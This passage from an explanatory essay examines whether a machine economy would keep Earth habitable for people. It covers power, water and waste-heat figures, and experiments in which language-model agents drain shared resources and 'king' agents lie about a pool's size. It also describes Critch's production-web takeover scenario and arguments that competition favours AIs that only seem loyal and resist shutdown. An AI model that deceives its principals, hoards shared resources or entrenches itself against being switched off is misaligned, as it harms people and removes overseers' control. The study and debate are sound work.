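| Clean air | Little dust, salt or corrosive gas, and extreme purity in chip factories | Clean outdoor air, if they filtered their own | Only for some pollutants |
| Electricity supply | A constant supply | Nothing; storage covers only short gaps | Almost at once |
| Skilled human labour | People to run mines, power grids, chip factories and repairs | Potentially all of it, with capable enough robots | Yes today; no if robots replaced it |

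Oxygen and farmland are the worst cases for people. Some data centres already keep the air around their servers at about 15% oxygen to prevent fires. Healthy visitors can tolerate that for a while, but the data centres' owners would lose nothing if the level fell to 5%, where people quickly lose consciousness. Machines need farmland only as long as they need the people it feeds.

Machines would not need air to be clean in all the ways that humans do. Hydrogen sulphide corrodes copper and silver, so removing it would benefit machines as well as people. But carbon monoxide kills people without harming circuits, so air that machines had cleaned for their own use could still be deadly. Machines would also probably clean only the air inside their buildings.

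Electricity, which machines need most, is not among the conditions humans need. The machines' owners would defend the supply vigorously, but that would protect people only if the power stations and grid also served them. For example, a solar farm can power a data centre even if it replaced the fields that fed a town.

### How much power and water?

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), whose *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) gives total world consumption in 2025 as 28,600 terawatt-hours, so data centres used only about 1.7% of it. But their use grew by 17% in a year, and the part devoted mainly to AI grew by 50%.

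AI's electricity use has kept growing despite gains in efficiency. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But people have also taken up video generation and agents, which can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text. By 2027, a rack of servers the size of a large refrigerator could need as much power at its peak as 65 households. Developers who cannot get a grid connection fast enough are turning to gas. The IEA expects on-site gas generators to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts to data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

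Estimates of water use differ enormously, mainly because some count only cooling water. *Tech Thirst*, written by Le and Selvaraju for the consultancy Rystad Energy, puts direct cooling at 222 billion litres in 2025 and 644 billion in 2030, or 388 billion if operators work hard to save water. The engineering firm Arup cites an IEA estimate of 560 billion litres a year, which would rise to 1.2 trillion in 2030. Travel Tomorrow describes a UN University report that puts the water used to generate data centres' electricity at 4.5 trillion litres in 2025. That is about 10 litres per kilowatt-hour, whereas Rystad's figure for cooling implies less than half a litre.

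Even the largest of these figures is about 0.1% of the fresh water that people withdraw each year, but the strain is local. Le and Selvaraju expect places with high or extremely high water stress to account for 34% of data centres' direct consumption by 2030. The UN University report gives the example of Google's data centre in Mesa, Arizona, where water authorities had warned of chronic drought.

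Water is one of the more hopeful cases for people, because machines that run short of it have reason to use less. Amazon's data centres used 0.02 litres per kilowatt-hour in Stockholm in 2025 and 2.85 in Jakarta, so climate and design make a great difference. Dry cooling, which blows air over the hot equipment's radiators instead of evaporating water, can save about 2.15 litres for every kilowatt-hour the computers use, but it takes an extra 0.30 to 0.74 kilowatt-hours. An owner who switched to dry cooling in a drought would leave more water for a neighbouring town while using more power and releasing more heat. Some of the water saving would be lost if the extra power came from a plant that used a lot of water.

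### How long will machines need people?

At present, machines depend on skilled human workers, and therefore on the conditions those workers need. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that people run the power plants and make the spare parts. It estimates that graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, last about five to seven years. If the average is six, owners have to replace about a sixth of them every year to keep the same number. A handful of companies dominate each stage of the supply chain, and much of what their engineers know is not written down. An AI that killed everyone today would soon lose its electricity, and then its hardware.

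Researchers disagree about how long a more capable AI could survive without people. Some think it could run existing chips gently to make them last for decades, and use simple robots to collect more chips and solar panels from abandoned buildings. Others expect the robots to break down within weeks or months without the industries that supply their parts. Even the optimists accept that the machines would take a long time to rebuild a chip industry.

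The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposes watching for self-sufficiency, the point at which a population of AI systems could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) considers this plausible within five to ten years. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she calls it more likely than not within ten. She also suggests earlier milestones based on how many people a given population of AI systems needs, and whether those people need expertise or can just follow an AI's directions.

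The number of workers that machines need matters because a small workforce could survive without a habitable planet. Suppose a machine economy needed ten million human workers, about 0.1% of today's population. Machines could house them in sealed, air-conditioned buildings and feed them from indoor farms. The need for those workers would not protect the rest of humanity. Today's supply chain protects people better because it is so large and interconnected. Chip engineers depend on farmers, doctors, teachers and the rest of a working society, and nobody knows how much of that society the chip industry could do without.

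This protection also weakens as automation advances. An AI company that replaces scarce technicians with robots gains an advantage over its competitors, but it also removes one reason a disaster for people would be a disaster for machines. Machines could stop depending on people without anyone planning it, as the AI researcher Andrew Critch's "production web" scenario illustrates.

### What waste heat would do

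Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, which makes it possible to calculate roughly when their growth would warm the planet. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, start from the balance between the energy that Earth absorbs and the energy it radiates. With their figures for the present Earth, waste heat alone warms the surface by:

ΔT = 288 × [(1 + Q / 238)^¼ − 1]

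Here ΔT is the warming in degrees Celsius, and Q is the waste heat in watts per square metre, averaged over the whole planet. The 288 is Earth's present average temperature in kelvins (about 15 °C), and 238 is the sunlight Earth absorbs, also in watts per square metre.

World energy use now gives a Q of about 0.04, enough for a warming of roughly 0.01 °C. The greenhouse gases that people have added to the air have a heating effect of about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as large. To warm the planet by 1 °C, waste heat would have to reach about 3.3 watts per square metre:

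3.3 / 0.04 ≈ 80 times today's energy use

At a growth rate of 3% a year, the time needed is ln(80) / ln(1.03), or about 148 years. If energy use doubled every two years, an 80-fold increase would take 6.3 doublings, or about 13 years. The same formula gives the dates for greater warming:

| Warming from waste heat alone | Energy use compared with today | Growth of 3% a year | Doubling every two years |
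|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 80 times | 148 years | 13 years |
| 6 °C | 510 times | 211 years | 18 years |
| 12 °C | 1,050 times | 235 years | 20 years |

Balbi and Lingam choose 6 °C because one set of ecological models suggests that rapid warming of that size could cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. They cite 12 °C as a level that could make large parts of Earth uninhabitable for people. If warming doubled every two years, it would go from a barely harmful 1 °C to 12 °C in about seven years. A population that waited for clear damage before slowing down would have very little time left.

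These figures leave out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warm air holds. If feedbacks amplified the warming from waste heat as much as they amplify the warming from carbon dioxide, about 30 times today's energy use would be enough to cause 1 °C of warming. Energy use would reach that level in about 115 years if it grew 3% a year, or in about 10 years if it doubled every two years.

Neither growth rate describes world energy use today. Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) reports that electricity demand grew by 3% in 2025, about 2.3 times as fast as total energy demand. Total demand therefore grew by about 1.3%, and at that rate the 80-fold increase would take about 340 years. Energy use by AI-focused data centres is more than doubling every two years, but from a tiny base. If all data centres doubled their use every two years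 from 485 terawatt-hours, they would take about 30 years, not 13, to produce enough heat on their own for 1 °C of warming.

Some published dates start from the world's total energy use rather than data centres' share. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026), Robert Nachtrieb and Steven Smith calculate when waste heat would bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water, which they call the Kelvin limit. At 15% growth a year, roughly AI's recent rate, this would take 67 years. Energy use would grow by a factor of about 22,000 in that time, which is enough only if all the world's energy use grows at AI's pace from the start. Starting from data centres' present share would add about 40 years. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a post on DSHR's Blog, makes the more important objection that people would die long before the oceans boiled.

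The source of the energy also affects how much the planet warms. Balbi and Lingam find that even solar power adds heat, because dark panels absorb sunlight that the ground would have reflected. In their idealised case of perfect panels, it adds about 30% as much heat as nuclear or fossil energy would, and real panels add more. Zhu and Zhu are less cautious and call solar power thermally safe because it only redirects heat that was already arriving.

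With solar power, though, people would run out of land before waste heat became the main problem. Eighty times today's energy use is about 1,600 terawatts, or 11 watts for every square metre of land on Earth. Solar farms produce roughly 5 to 20 watts per square metre of their site, averaged over the year. Machines that relied on them would have to cover most or all of the land, including farmland, to produce that much. To avoid this, they would need panels at sea or in space, or a great deal of nuclear power.

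Shortages of chips, turbines or money may well stop the growth much earlier, and the IEA already reports bottlenecks in all three. But if those shortages eased, the machines' heat limits would be a poor safeguard for humans. At 12 °C of warming, Earth's average temperature would be about 27 °C, and a server designed for cooling water at 45 °C could still run in most places.

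## What do today's AI agents do with a resource they share?

Machines may have no reason to protect oxygen or farmland, but they do need some things that can run out, such as power and cooling water. Several groups of researchers have tested whether AI agents preserve a shared resource they depend on. In most of these tests, a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, makes each agent's choices. The tests are small and artificial, but they are the nearest thing to a direct check on whether competing agents look after shared conditions.

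### A lake with five fishers

A common-pool resource is a limited resource that is hard to keep others from using, and whatever one user takes leaves less for the rest. In the usual experiment, five agents fish a lake that can hold 100 tonnes of fish. Each month, each agent privately chooses how much to catch. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tonnes. From a full lake, the agents can sustainably catch at most 50 tonnes a month, or 10 each, because the other 50 double back to 100. If the stock falls below 5 tonnes, it collapses permanently.

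Suppose each agent takes 12 tonnes a month instead of 10. The first month's catch is 60 tonnes, and the remaining 40 grow to 80. The second month's catch leaves 20, which grow to 40. In the third month the agents try to take 60 tonnes, but only 40 are left. They catch 160 tonnes in total before the fish run out. Had each taken 10 tonnes a month, they would have caught 600 over a year.

A single greedy agent does less damage. If one agent takes 20 tonnes while the others take 10 each, the lake starts the next month at 80 tonnes, and the sustainable share drops from 10 tonnes to 8. The greedy agent gains 10 tonnes in the first month, but every agent then loses 2 tonnes a month. Over the remaining eleven months, each loses 22 tonnes, so even a selfish agent does better by holding back, as long as it cares about the whole year and the others hold back too.

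### GovSim and later fisheries

Piatti, Jin and colleagues built this game as a platform called GovSim in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). They added two scenarios with the same arithmetic, a pasture and a polluted river, and let the agents talk after each harvest. They ran fifteen models five times in each of the three scenarios. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs, and Claude 3 Opus did so in 7. Most of the models never did, and several exhausted the stock in the first month of every run.

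Overuse was 21% lower when the agents could communicate. A prompt that asked each agent to consider what would happen if everybody did the same also helped. When a newcomer joined with instructions to maximise its own profit, GPT-4o succeeded in 5 runs instead of 8, although in some runs the other agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

Later results on similar games are often better, but the rules matter at least as much as the models. In a 2026 study of four agents with a pool of $120, described below, groups of equal GPT-4o agents kept the pool in every run. That game pays agents for what they leave in the pool. An agent earns $1 by taking $3 and 75 cents by leaving it there, so taking it gains only 25 cents, even before the pool regrows. In GovSim, by contrast, fish left in the lake earn nothing that month.

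Agents may also need accurate information about the resource. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), agents built industry and armies while sharing a biosphere, and everyone lost if it was completely depleted. The researchers falsely told the agents that green energy would make the biosphere regrow. Agents that could see its current state, or had a record of whether their neighbours kept their word, depleted it less. Announcing planned attacks also lowered the risk of extinction, even though the agents kept fighting and sometimes lied about their plans.

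### Draining an energy reserve

GovSim shows that agents often fail, but not how scarce a resource has to be before they do. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) varied only the scarcity. Four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) acted as small electricity producers with surplus power by day and a shortage at night. Each agent could store power in its own battery, give some to a shared reserve, request power from that reserve, or switch off part of its demand. The ordinary grid supplied anything still missing, and the agents were told to use it as little as possible.

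The agents' main instruction was to keep their own service running. The prompt included a warning that heavy use of the reserve could reduce how much it could hold for the whole group, but no instruction to preserve it. The agents could see the reserve's level, condition and expected inflow. They could not communicate, and they were not told that the game would last 24 rounds.

The reserve could hold 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and started half full. Leaving out the agents' own contributions, it renewed itself each round by:

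r × S × (1 − S / K)

Here S is the amount in the reserve, K is its capacity and r is the renewal rate. Renewal is fastest when the reserve is half full, and it stops when the reserve is empty. Every night each agent needed 10 kWh and had at most 7.25 kWh of its own, so the four were short by at least 11 kWh in total. The researchers varied r to set the fastest possible renewal above, at or below 11 kWh.

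The last three columns give the average shortfall below the half-full level, over ten runs per model.

| Need compared with peak renewal | Peak renewal per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 times | 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Equal | 11.00 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 1.1 times | 10.00 kWh | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 1.2 times | 9.17 kWh | 39% | 46% | 58% |

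All three models kept the reserve when renewal could cover their needs but ran it down when it could not. At the highest scarcity, the agents emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. The average round in which it ran out ranged from 14 for Grok to 20 for GPT. Over the first 12 rounds, the agents' requests averaged 1.21 times peak renewal and their combined need was 1.2 times, so they requested about as much as they would have without scarcity. GPT requested somewhat less, at 1.04 times peak renewal, and Gemini requested more, at 1.48 times.

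The agents would have needed only a little restraint to sustain the reserve. Peak renewal fell short of need by 1.83 kWh a round, or about 0.46 kWh per agent, less than 5% of what each used in a night. Delay widened this gap because renewal slows as the reserve shrinks. The reserve regained 9.17 kWh a round when it held 30 kWh, but only about 5.1 when it held 10 kWh, so the gap more than tripled. The agents themselves bore the consequences, with between 93% and 99% of the grid power they had to fall back on coming in the second half of the run.

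To test whether the depletion was avoidable, the researchers calculated how an ideal planner maximising the whole group's service would act in the same conditions, and how four ideal agents would act if each maximised only its own service. Both calculations weighted future service by a discount factor. With a factor of 0.95, service ten rounds away counts for about 60% as much as service now, and both the planner and the selfish agents preserved the reserve. With a factor of 0.90, service ten rounds away counts for about 35% as much, and the selfish agents drained the reserve almost exactly as Grok did.

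Selfishness alone does not explain the failure, since sufficiently patient selfish agents would have kept the reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say the language models behaved like impatient agents, but don't claim to know why. Planning poorly, misunderstanding how the reserve renews, or failing to coordinate could each produce the same decline. The calculations are approximate because they consider only agents that follow a constant policy.

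More reasoning before each decision helped only Gemini, whose average shortfall at the highest scarcity dropped from 46% to 10%. GPT's and Grok's shortfalls did not change significantly. Slow recovery does not explain the depletion, because all three models ran the reserve down even further when it renewed faster and need rose in proportion.

This experiment was designed to meet the first of the four conditions for spontaneous protection, because the agents are harmed when the reserve runs out. It did not meet the second or the fourth. The agents did not cut their demand enough to stop the reserve from falling, and most of the harm reached them only after it was too late.

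### Hundreds of agents

An economy would have far more than four agents. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested larger groups by asking each model for a strategy only once. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each described a strategy in words, then turned it into a short program. Half of the prompts asked for a selfish strategy and half for one that served the group. The programs then played each other in groups of 4 to 256 for 20 rounds, without communicating.

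In the common-pool game, an agent takes either a restrained share of the stock or twice as much. In a group of four, an agent that takes the larger share removes an extra 1/8 of the stock, which it will soon notice in its own harvests. In a group of 64, it removes an extra 1/128.

The researchers also simulated 512 users who copied the model and attitude of users whose agents earned more. When the agents played in groups of four, the population ended up with 91% of the best possible total payoff. In groups of 64, it ended up with 15%, and selfish strategies made up 81% of the population. Small groups do better partly because some happen to contain only restrained agents, which earn more, so other users copy them. If half of all agents are restrained, about one in 16 groups of four will contain only restrained agents, but almost no groups of 64 will. The same kind of selection between communities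 helped the flasks of microbes that exchanged fluid. Small groups also did better because even Gemini's selfish strategies did little harm in groups of four.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a different game. Six agents with 40 units each pay into a fund over ten rounds, and if the fund misses its target of 120, a disaster may destroy everything they have kept. Within one group, whoever pays least always ends up with most, and a population of only six agents came to favour the model that paid least. When 30 agents mixed at random in groups of six, missing the target lowered members' earnings, and when the risk of disaster was moderate or high, the population favoured a model that paid exactly its fair share.

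Huynh and colleagues also found that much of the agents' cooperation was not a response to danger. Four of their five models paid about an equal share at every level of risk above zero, and four of the five paid even at zero risk, when paying only reduced their earnings. Several could correctly identify which choice earned more at a given risk but hardly changed what they paid. When told in the prompt that only their own earnings mattered, most models paid less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and its full share at high risk.

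Agents that always contribute a fair share, without adjusting to conditions, can sustain a shared resource only until those conditions change. Their generosity may come from training. If so, it is evidence about what developers can build into a model, and competition could remove it.

### Agents that make their own laws

The political economist Elinor Ostrom showed that human communities often preserve a commons by making and enforcing their own rules. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave AI agents a similar power. Five agents fished the lake from GovSim. Each needed 7 units of fish a round, from its catch or savings, or it starved. The agents could propose laws, written as short computer programs, which took effect if a majority voted for them. A law could cap catches, fine or expel members, or share out savings.

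Rehm tested eight models from four companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, and ran the game 40 times for each combination of lake and rules. The lake either stayed at full size or shrank during the game.

| Lake's final capacity | Sustainable catch at that size | Need of five agents | Runs without starvation, no laws | Runs without starvation, with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
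| 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 56 | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws seemed to help when fish were plentiful, but after a correction for the number of comparisons, the gain could have been due to chance. Laws made almost no difference when fish were scarce. The smallest lake could feed only four of the five agents, so expelling one in time would have saved the rest. The agents often proposed expulsion, but when the preview of a law named the agent to be expelled, they passed it only 1.6% of the time.

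Two changes each raised success on the smallest lake from 2.5% to 27.5%. One was letting the agents reason at length, and every resulting success involved a smaller group. The other was giving the community a treasury of 100 units at the start. The agents then mostly voted to share it out, and all five members survived in ten of the 40 runs. When one agent could enact laws alone, the success rate was 15%, which was not a statistically clear improvement.

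The models' votes depended heavily on how a law described its victim. In a separate test, Rehm showed them different versions of one law that removed a member. They approved it 8% of the time when the preview named the member and 55% of the time when the removal would happen later and the ballot named nobody. Most voters in the second case still mentioned the removal in their reasons. Naming the future victim lowered approval by 39 percentage points if the victim was the voter and by 5.5 points if it was someone else.

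Elected leadership, a gentler institution, did better. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, added elections to a GovSim fishery whose fish regrew at a varying rate. The winner set an agenda and reported on the harvest, but each agent still chose its own catch. Electing a leader raised survival time by 129% and total welfare by 55%. The researchers had given the candidates personalities that ranged from altruistic to competitive, and voters most often chose candidates who cared about the group. Elections might have achieved less if no candidate had cared about the group.

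Rules that agents adopt for themselves might also protect people, but people without a vote couldn't count on it. Rehm's results show that a group can save a lake by expelling some of those who depend on it, and that its members defend their own places much more firmly than anyone else's.

### One powerful member

Agents in a real economy would not have equal power. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested eleven models with the $120 pool mentioned above, which doubles each round after the agents take their shares and collapses if less than $12 is left. In one version, four equal agents could take up to $30 each. In the others, a fourth agent chose after seeing what the other three had taken. This agent was either a "boss", with the same $30 limit as the others, or a "king", who could take everything left. In the last version, the king could also lie to the others about the size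 of the pool.

The table shows how often the pool lasted all 12 rounds for six of the models, with five runs in each cell.

| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

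Across all eleven models, survival fell by 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king who could lie. The kings harmed themselves as well as their subjects. GPT-4o-mini's king took 96% of what was left and ended the game in the first round. The group had earned about $42 in total, compared with about $1,030 for four equal copies of the same model.

When asked separately for a sustainable amount to take, GPT-4o-mini answered correctly every time, so the cause was not an inability to do the arithmetic. The models whose kings left most of the pool alone did best, so the outcome depended mainly on one agent's restraint.

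### Copies that think alike

Many real agents will have no chance to talk before they act. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran GovSim without communication, using five copies of Qwen3.5-35B. On average, the resource lasted 26.5% of the 12 rounds. Asking each agent to predict what the others would do and respond to that prediction raised this only to 32.2%. An agent that expects the others to overfish has a reason to take its fish first, and identical agents all reach that conclusion.

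A different set of instructions raised the figure to 85.2%. Each agent had to work out from the shared situation whether the group should divide the resource, and then take the share that matched its label, from A0 to A4. The copies arrived at compatible shares without exchanging messages because they reasoned alike. But the researchers had supplied a large part of the solution by telling the agents to look for resources that one agent's use takes from the others, and to divide these.

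Similar reasoning can also leave a resource underused, even with some of the strongest models of late 2026. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 16 agents sent jobs to two servers before a deadline. One server had failed and recovered, but the outdated official status report still listed it as down. In one test, nine jobs remained for the last round. The recovered server could process six and the other server two, and the agents saw a record showing that the recovered server worked.

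In all 24 trials that also explained how the server could recover, all nine copies of Claude Haiku 5.5 chose the recovered server. Six jobs succeeded in each trial and the other server went unused, although any agent that switched to it would certainly have succeeded. The other models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, also left capacity unused. Giving each agent a different number, without saying how to use it, spread the requests more evenly for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

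In Dyke and Weaver's terms, these copies count as a single component, since they have the same information and tend to push together.

### How much weight the experiments can bear

Server capacity does not shrink when agents overuse it, so Ezaki and colleagues' experiment provides little evidence about conservation. The studies with a resource that regrows used smaller or older models. A stronger model might well plan further ahead. GPT-4o planned further ahead than most of its rivals in 2024, and Gemini did so when it had more time to reason. But greater ability does not reliably help. *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) cites a finding by Mori and Johnson that larger models overloaded a shared resource more often. That comparison involved only three or four agents, and the models differed in their prompts as well as their size.

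The games are also short, usually 12 to 24 rounds, and the agents get their goals from a paragraph of instructions. Small changes to those instructions can reverse the result. On Rehm's smallest lake, 91% of voters accepted their own removal when one sentence about duty to the community was added, compared with 2.5% when the added sentence was about self-interest. Such results can show what is possible, but they are a poor guide to how often it would happen among agents with lasting goals and years of experience.

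Something similar already happens outside the laboratory. Willis and colleagues mention that AI companies' programs, competing to download training data, overloaded some small code-hosting websites until they went offline. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents managing energy or water could overload a transmission line or overdraw a reservoir, even if each agent makes sensible decisions for its own client.

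Even agents that succeeded in these games might not meet people's needs. GovSim counts a run as a success if the stock stays above the point of collapse for a year. Five agents that each took 2 tonnes a month from a lake of 20 would pass, because the remaining 10 tonnes would double back to 20. Their total catch would be 10 tonnes a month, so a town that needed 40 tonnes a month from the lake would starve even though the stock was stable.

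The agents in these experiments also had a better reason to conserve than machines may have in the cases that matter most to people. They needed the fish, money or electricity they shared, and they lost it when they took too much. Agents that wanted the lake only to cool their computers could have killed every fish without losing anything they needed.

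## Would trade and ownership protect people where ecology does not?

AI agents in a real economy have owners and customers, while the agents in the fishing games answered to nobody and sold nothing outside their group. An AI agent that doesn't need breathable air might still help preserve it if people, who do need it, own the agent, pay it or chose its goals.

### Owners, customers and goals

Trade and ownership can protect people's food supply even if machines don't need food. A firm run entirely by AI might want a wheat field for its solar panels. If a person owns the field, the firm has to buy or rent it, and the owner can refuse. If people will pay enough for bread, growing wheat will be profitable for some other machine. And if the firm's shareholders eat bread, and its AI managers pursue what the shareholders want, the firm won't knowingly starve them.

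People wouldn't need jobs either. Retired people already live on pensions, savings and rent, and anyone who owned land or shares could do the same in an economy where machines did all the work. Machines might respect such property out of self-interest, since they would need contracts and courts to deal with one another. A court that let a firm seize a farmer's field might next let a rival seize the firm's factory.

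History gives little support for that last hope. Native American tribes held about 138 million acres in 1887. Federal law then divided up their land and opened much of it to settlers, and by 1934 the tribes held about 48 million acres. The settlers' titles stayed secure throughout. A society can reliably protect property within one group while taking it from another, as long as everyone can tell the groups apart, as they could with people and machines.

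Ownership also covers only part of what people need. Property and trade can protect farmland and some water, because an owner can fence a field or a well and sell what it produces. Nobody can fence off a share of the atmosphere, and no single customer can buy a cooler climate, so protecting air and climate requires an agreement among a great many owners, or a government that can bind them.

### The price of sparing people

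Optimists add that supporting people would cost little. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts of power. If a machine economy used 80 times as much in total, supplying everyone at today's rate would take 1.25% of that power, and at 1,000 times as much it would take 0.1%. People who owned even a small share of such an economy could pay for that themselves.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued that competition would be slow to punish this sort of spending. Suppose the average investor reinvests 99% of its income, while one who cares about people reinvests 95% and spends the rest on them. If both earn the same returns, then by the time the economy has grown by a factor G, the caring investor's share of it has shrunk to this fraction of its old size:

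G^(0.95/0.99 − 1)

When the economy is 10,000 times larger, the caring investor still has 69% of their original share of it. (Christiano estimated roughly half.) The investor is by then nearly 7,000 times richer than at the start, and in little danger of disappearing.

But even if feeding and housing people took only 1% of output, keeping the planet habitable would also restrict what machines could do with the other 99%. At 80 times today's energy use, waste heat alone would warm Earth by about 1 °C, and at 1,000 times by nearly 12 °C. To protect people who live outdoors, a machine economy would at some point have to stop growing on Earth or grow elsewhere. Keeping people in sealed, cooled buildings would cost far less. The low cost of supporting people is therefore a decent reason to expect that a rich machine economy could keep them alive, but a much weaker reason to expect that it would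 leave them a planet where they can live outdoors.

### The production web

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells the best-known story of trade failing to protect people. In it, software that helps managers run companies works so well that managers let it direct their staff, and firms that don't do the same fall behind. Mostly automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities start trading with one another and with factories that can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that can operate without supplies or services from other firms. One member automates engineering, and within a few years machines have replaced nearly all the workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

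At first people do very well, with plentiful and cheap goods. This makes it hard to bring a competition case against the firms, because American competition law is based mainly on harm to consumers. Banks are too slow for the firms, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time people are certain that the firms' objectives conflict with human survival, they depend on the firms for their basic needs and can't shut them down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, none of them critical to the machines, dwindle until people can no longer survive.

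No firm in the story sets out to kill anyone, and removing any one of them would change little. Critch retells it with engineering automated before management, and again with banks that automate and keep up. In the bank version, governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms and boom, so the strict countries relax their rules or decline. Every version ends the same way. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that reaches its result whichever agents carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant, which gets there even if the leader changes or somebody briefly wanders off.

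Critch describes the pressure to produce as a control loop. It works much like the feedback on Daisyworld, except that it maintains production rather than the conditions for life. If a firm slows down to protect a river, faster rivals take its customers and production picks up again, but no similar loop protects the river.

The three resources he names are not equally at risk. The atmosphere holds about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen, and burning all the fossil fuel anyone could plausibly extract would use up perhaps 2 or 3% of it. Fields and fresh water could be lost within decades, but depleting the oxygen would take a very long time or an industry unlike any that exists.

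### Would loyal firms let the water run out?

In a 2021 reply to Critch, Christiano asked what had happened to the shareholders in Critch's scenario. He argued that a firm that served its owners would also automate, join the trading network and produce about as efficiently as any other firm, differing only in what it did with the proceeds. If food and water were running desperately short, its AI managers would put as much effort into securing them as other firms put into building factories. Christiano considered an AI that kept its owners content from day to day while leading them to their deaths a clear case of the misalignment that alignment research exists to prevent.

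Critch answered that loyalty comes in degrees and that competition weakens it. In Critch's example, an automated chief executive starts out checking its decisions with the board. The meetings slow the firm down, so the board tells the executive to consult it less, even though the executive warns that its decisions will then suit the board less well. Each board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law may make one harder to reach. Firms manage to agree on simple aims such as producing more, but not on complicated ones such as keeping people safe, and each board accepts a small loss of control.

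One argument is that repeated small losses can leave almost nothing, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. But this applies only if the losses compound and nobody makes up for them along the way, which is the point in dispute.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) gives some support to Critch's account of the neglected board meetings. In its formal model, an AI that can only give advice gains control as fast as its user stops second-guessing it, and the AI's own answers drive that rate. A test before launch might show that no single answer can do much harm and still miss this danger. The model covers an individual user, though, and a board with rivals to watch might be more suspicious, or might be busier and check the advice less often.

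Christiano's objection has a gap even if firms are perfectly loyal to their owners. Suppose 1,000 such firms each have a different owner. Some process earns a firm's owner $100 but does $300 of damage to the air, which all 1,000 owners share equally. Each owner gains $100 from their own firm's process and bears only 30 cents of its damage, so every firm adopts it. Each owner then has $100 in profit and $300 in damage. Loyal firms would secure a well or a field that their owners could keep for themselves, but they would need an agreement to secure the air.

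Another researcher in the exchange, Carl Shulman, thought they would get one. A handful of governments hold most of the world's economic and military power, and they already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, they would warn the leaders that everyone, including them, was about to die. Shulman compared the leaders' motive to the one that has kept nuclear powers from destroying each other, which is stronger than the motive for cutting emissions. Critch was less sure, and put at least a 10% chance on two or more cultures gradually giving up control of their technology this century until humanity died out. Shulman granted that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

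Christiano and Shulman have to assume that AI managers stay loyal when nobody is checking, that loyalty costs a firm little, and that governments can resolve problems that firms can't. They must also assume that enough people are owners, or that the owners care about those who aren't. Critch has to assume that skipping the checks brings a lasting advantage and that regulators don't catch up until it is too late. He must also assume that AI systems able to negotiate everything else fail to negotiate the one deal all their owners would welcome. That failure is the least believable part of his account if the systems are loyal, though it is quite believable if they only seem loyal.

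### Selection for seeming loyal

Dan Hendrycks gives a reason to expect the second case in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Competition selects for whatever helps an AI system spread, which includes being useful, merely appearing useful, and being hard to switch off. If one system is easy to deactivate and another is so entangled in daily operations that stopping it would be a nuisance, the entangled one is more likely to be running in ten years.

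Hendrycks then goes through the ways in which evolution produces cooperation and argues that none would extend to people. Reciprocity lasts only while each side has something to offer, and people rarely bother to cooperate with ravens. Kin selection favours helping a relative when

r × b > c

where r is how closely the two are related, b is the benefit to the relative and c is the cost to the helper. Between a machine and a person r is roughly zero, so no benefit is large enough. Selection between groups would favour groups made up only of AIs if people slowed a mixed group down.

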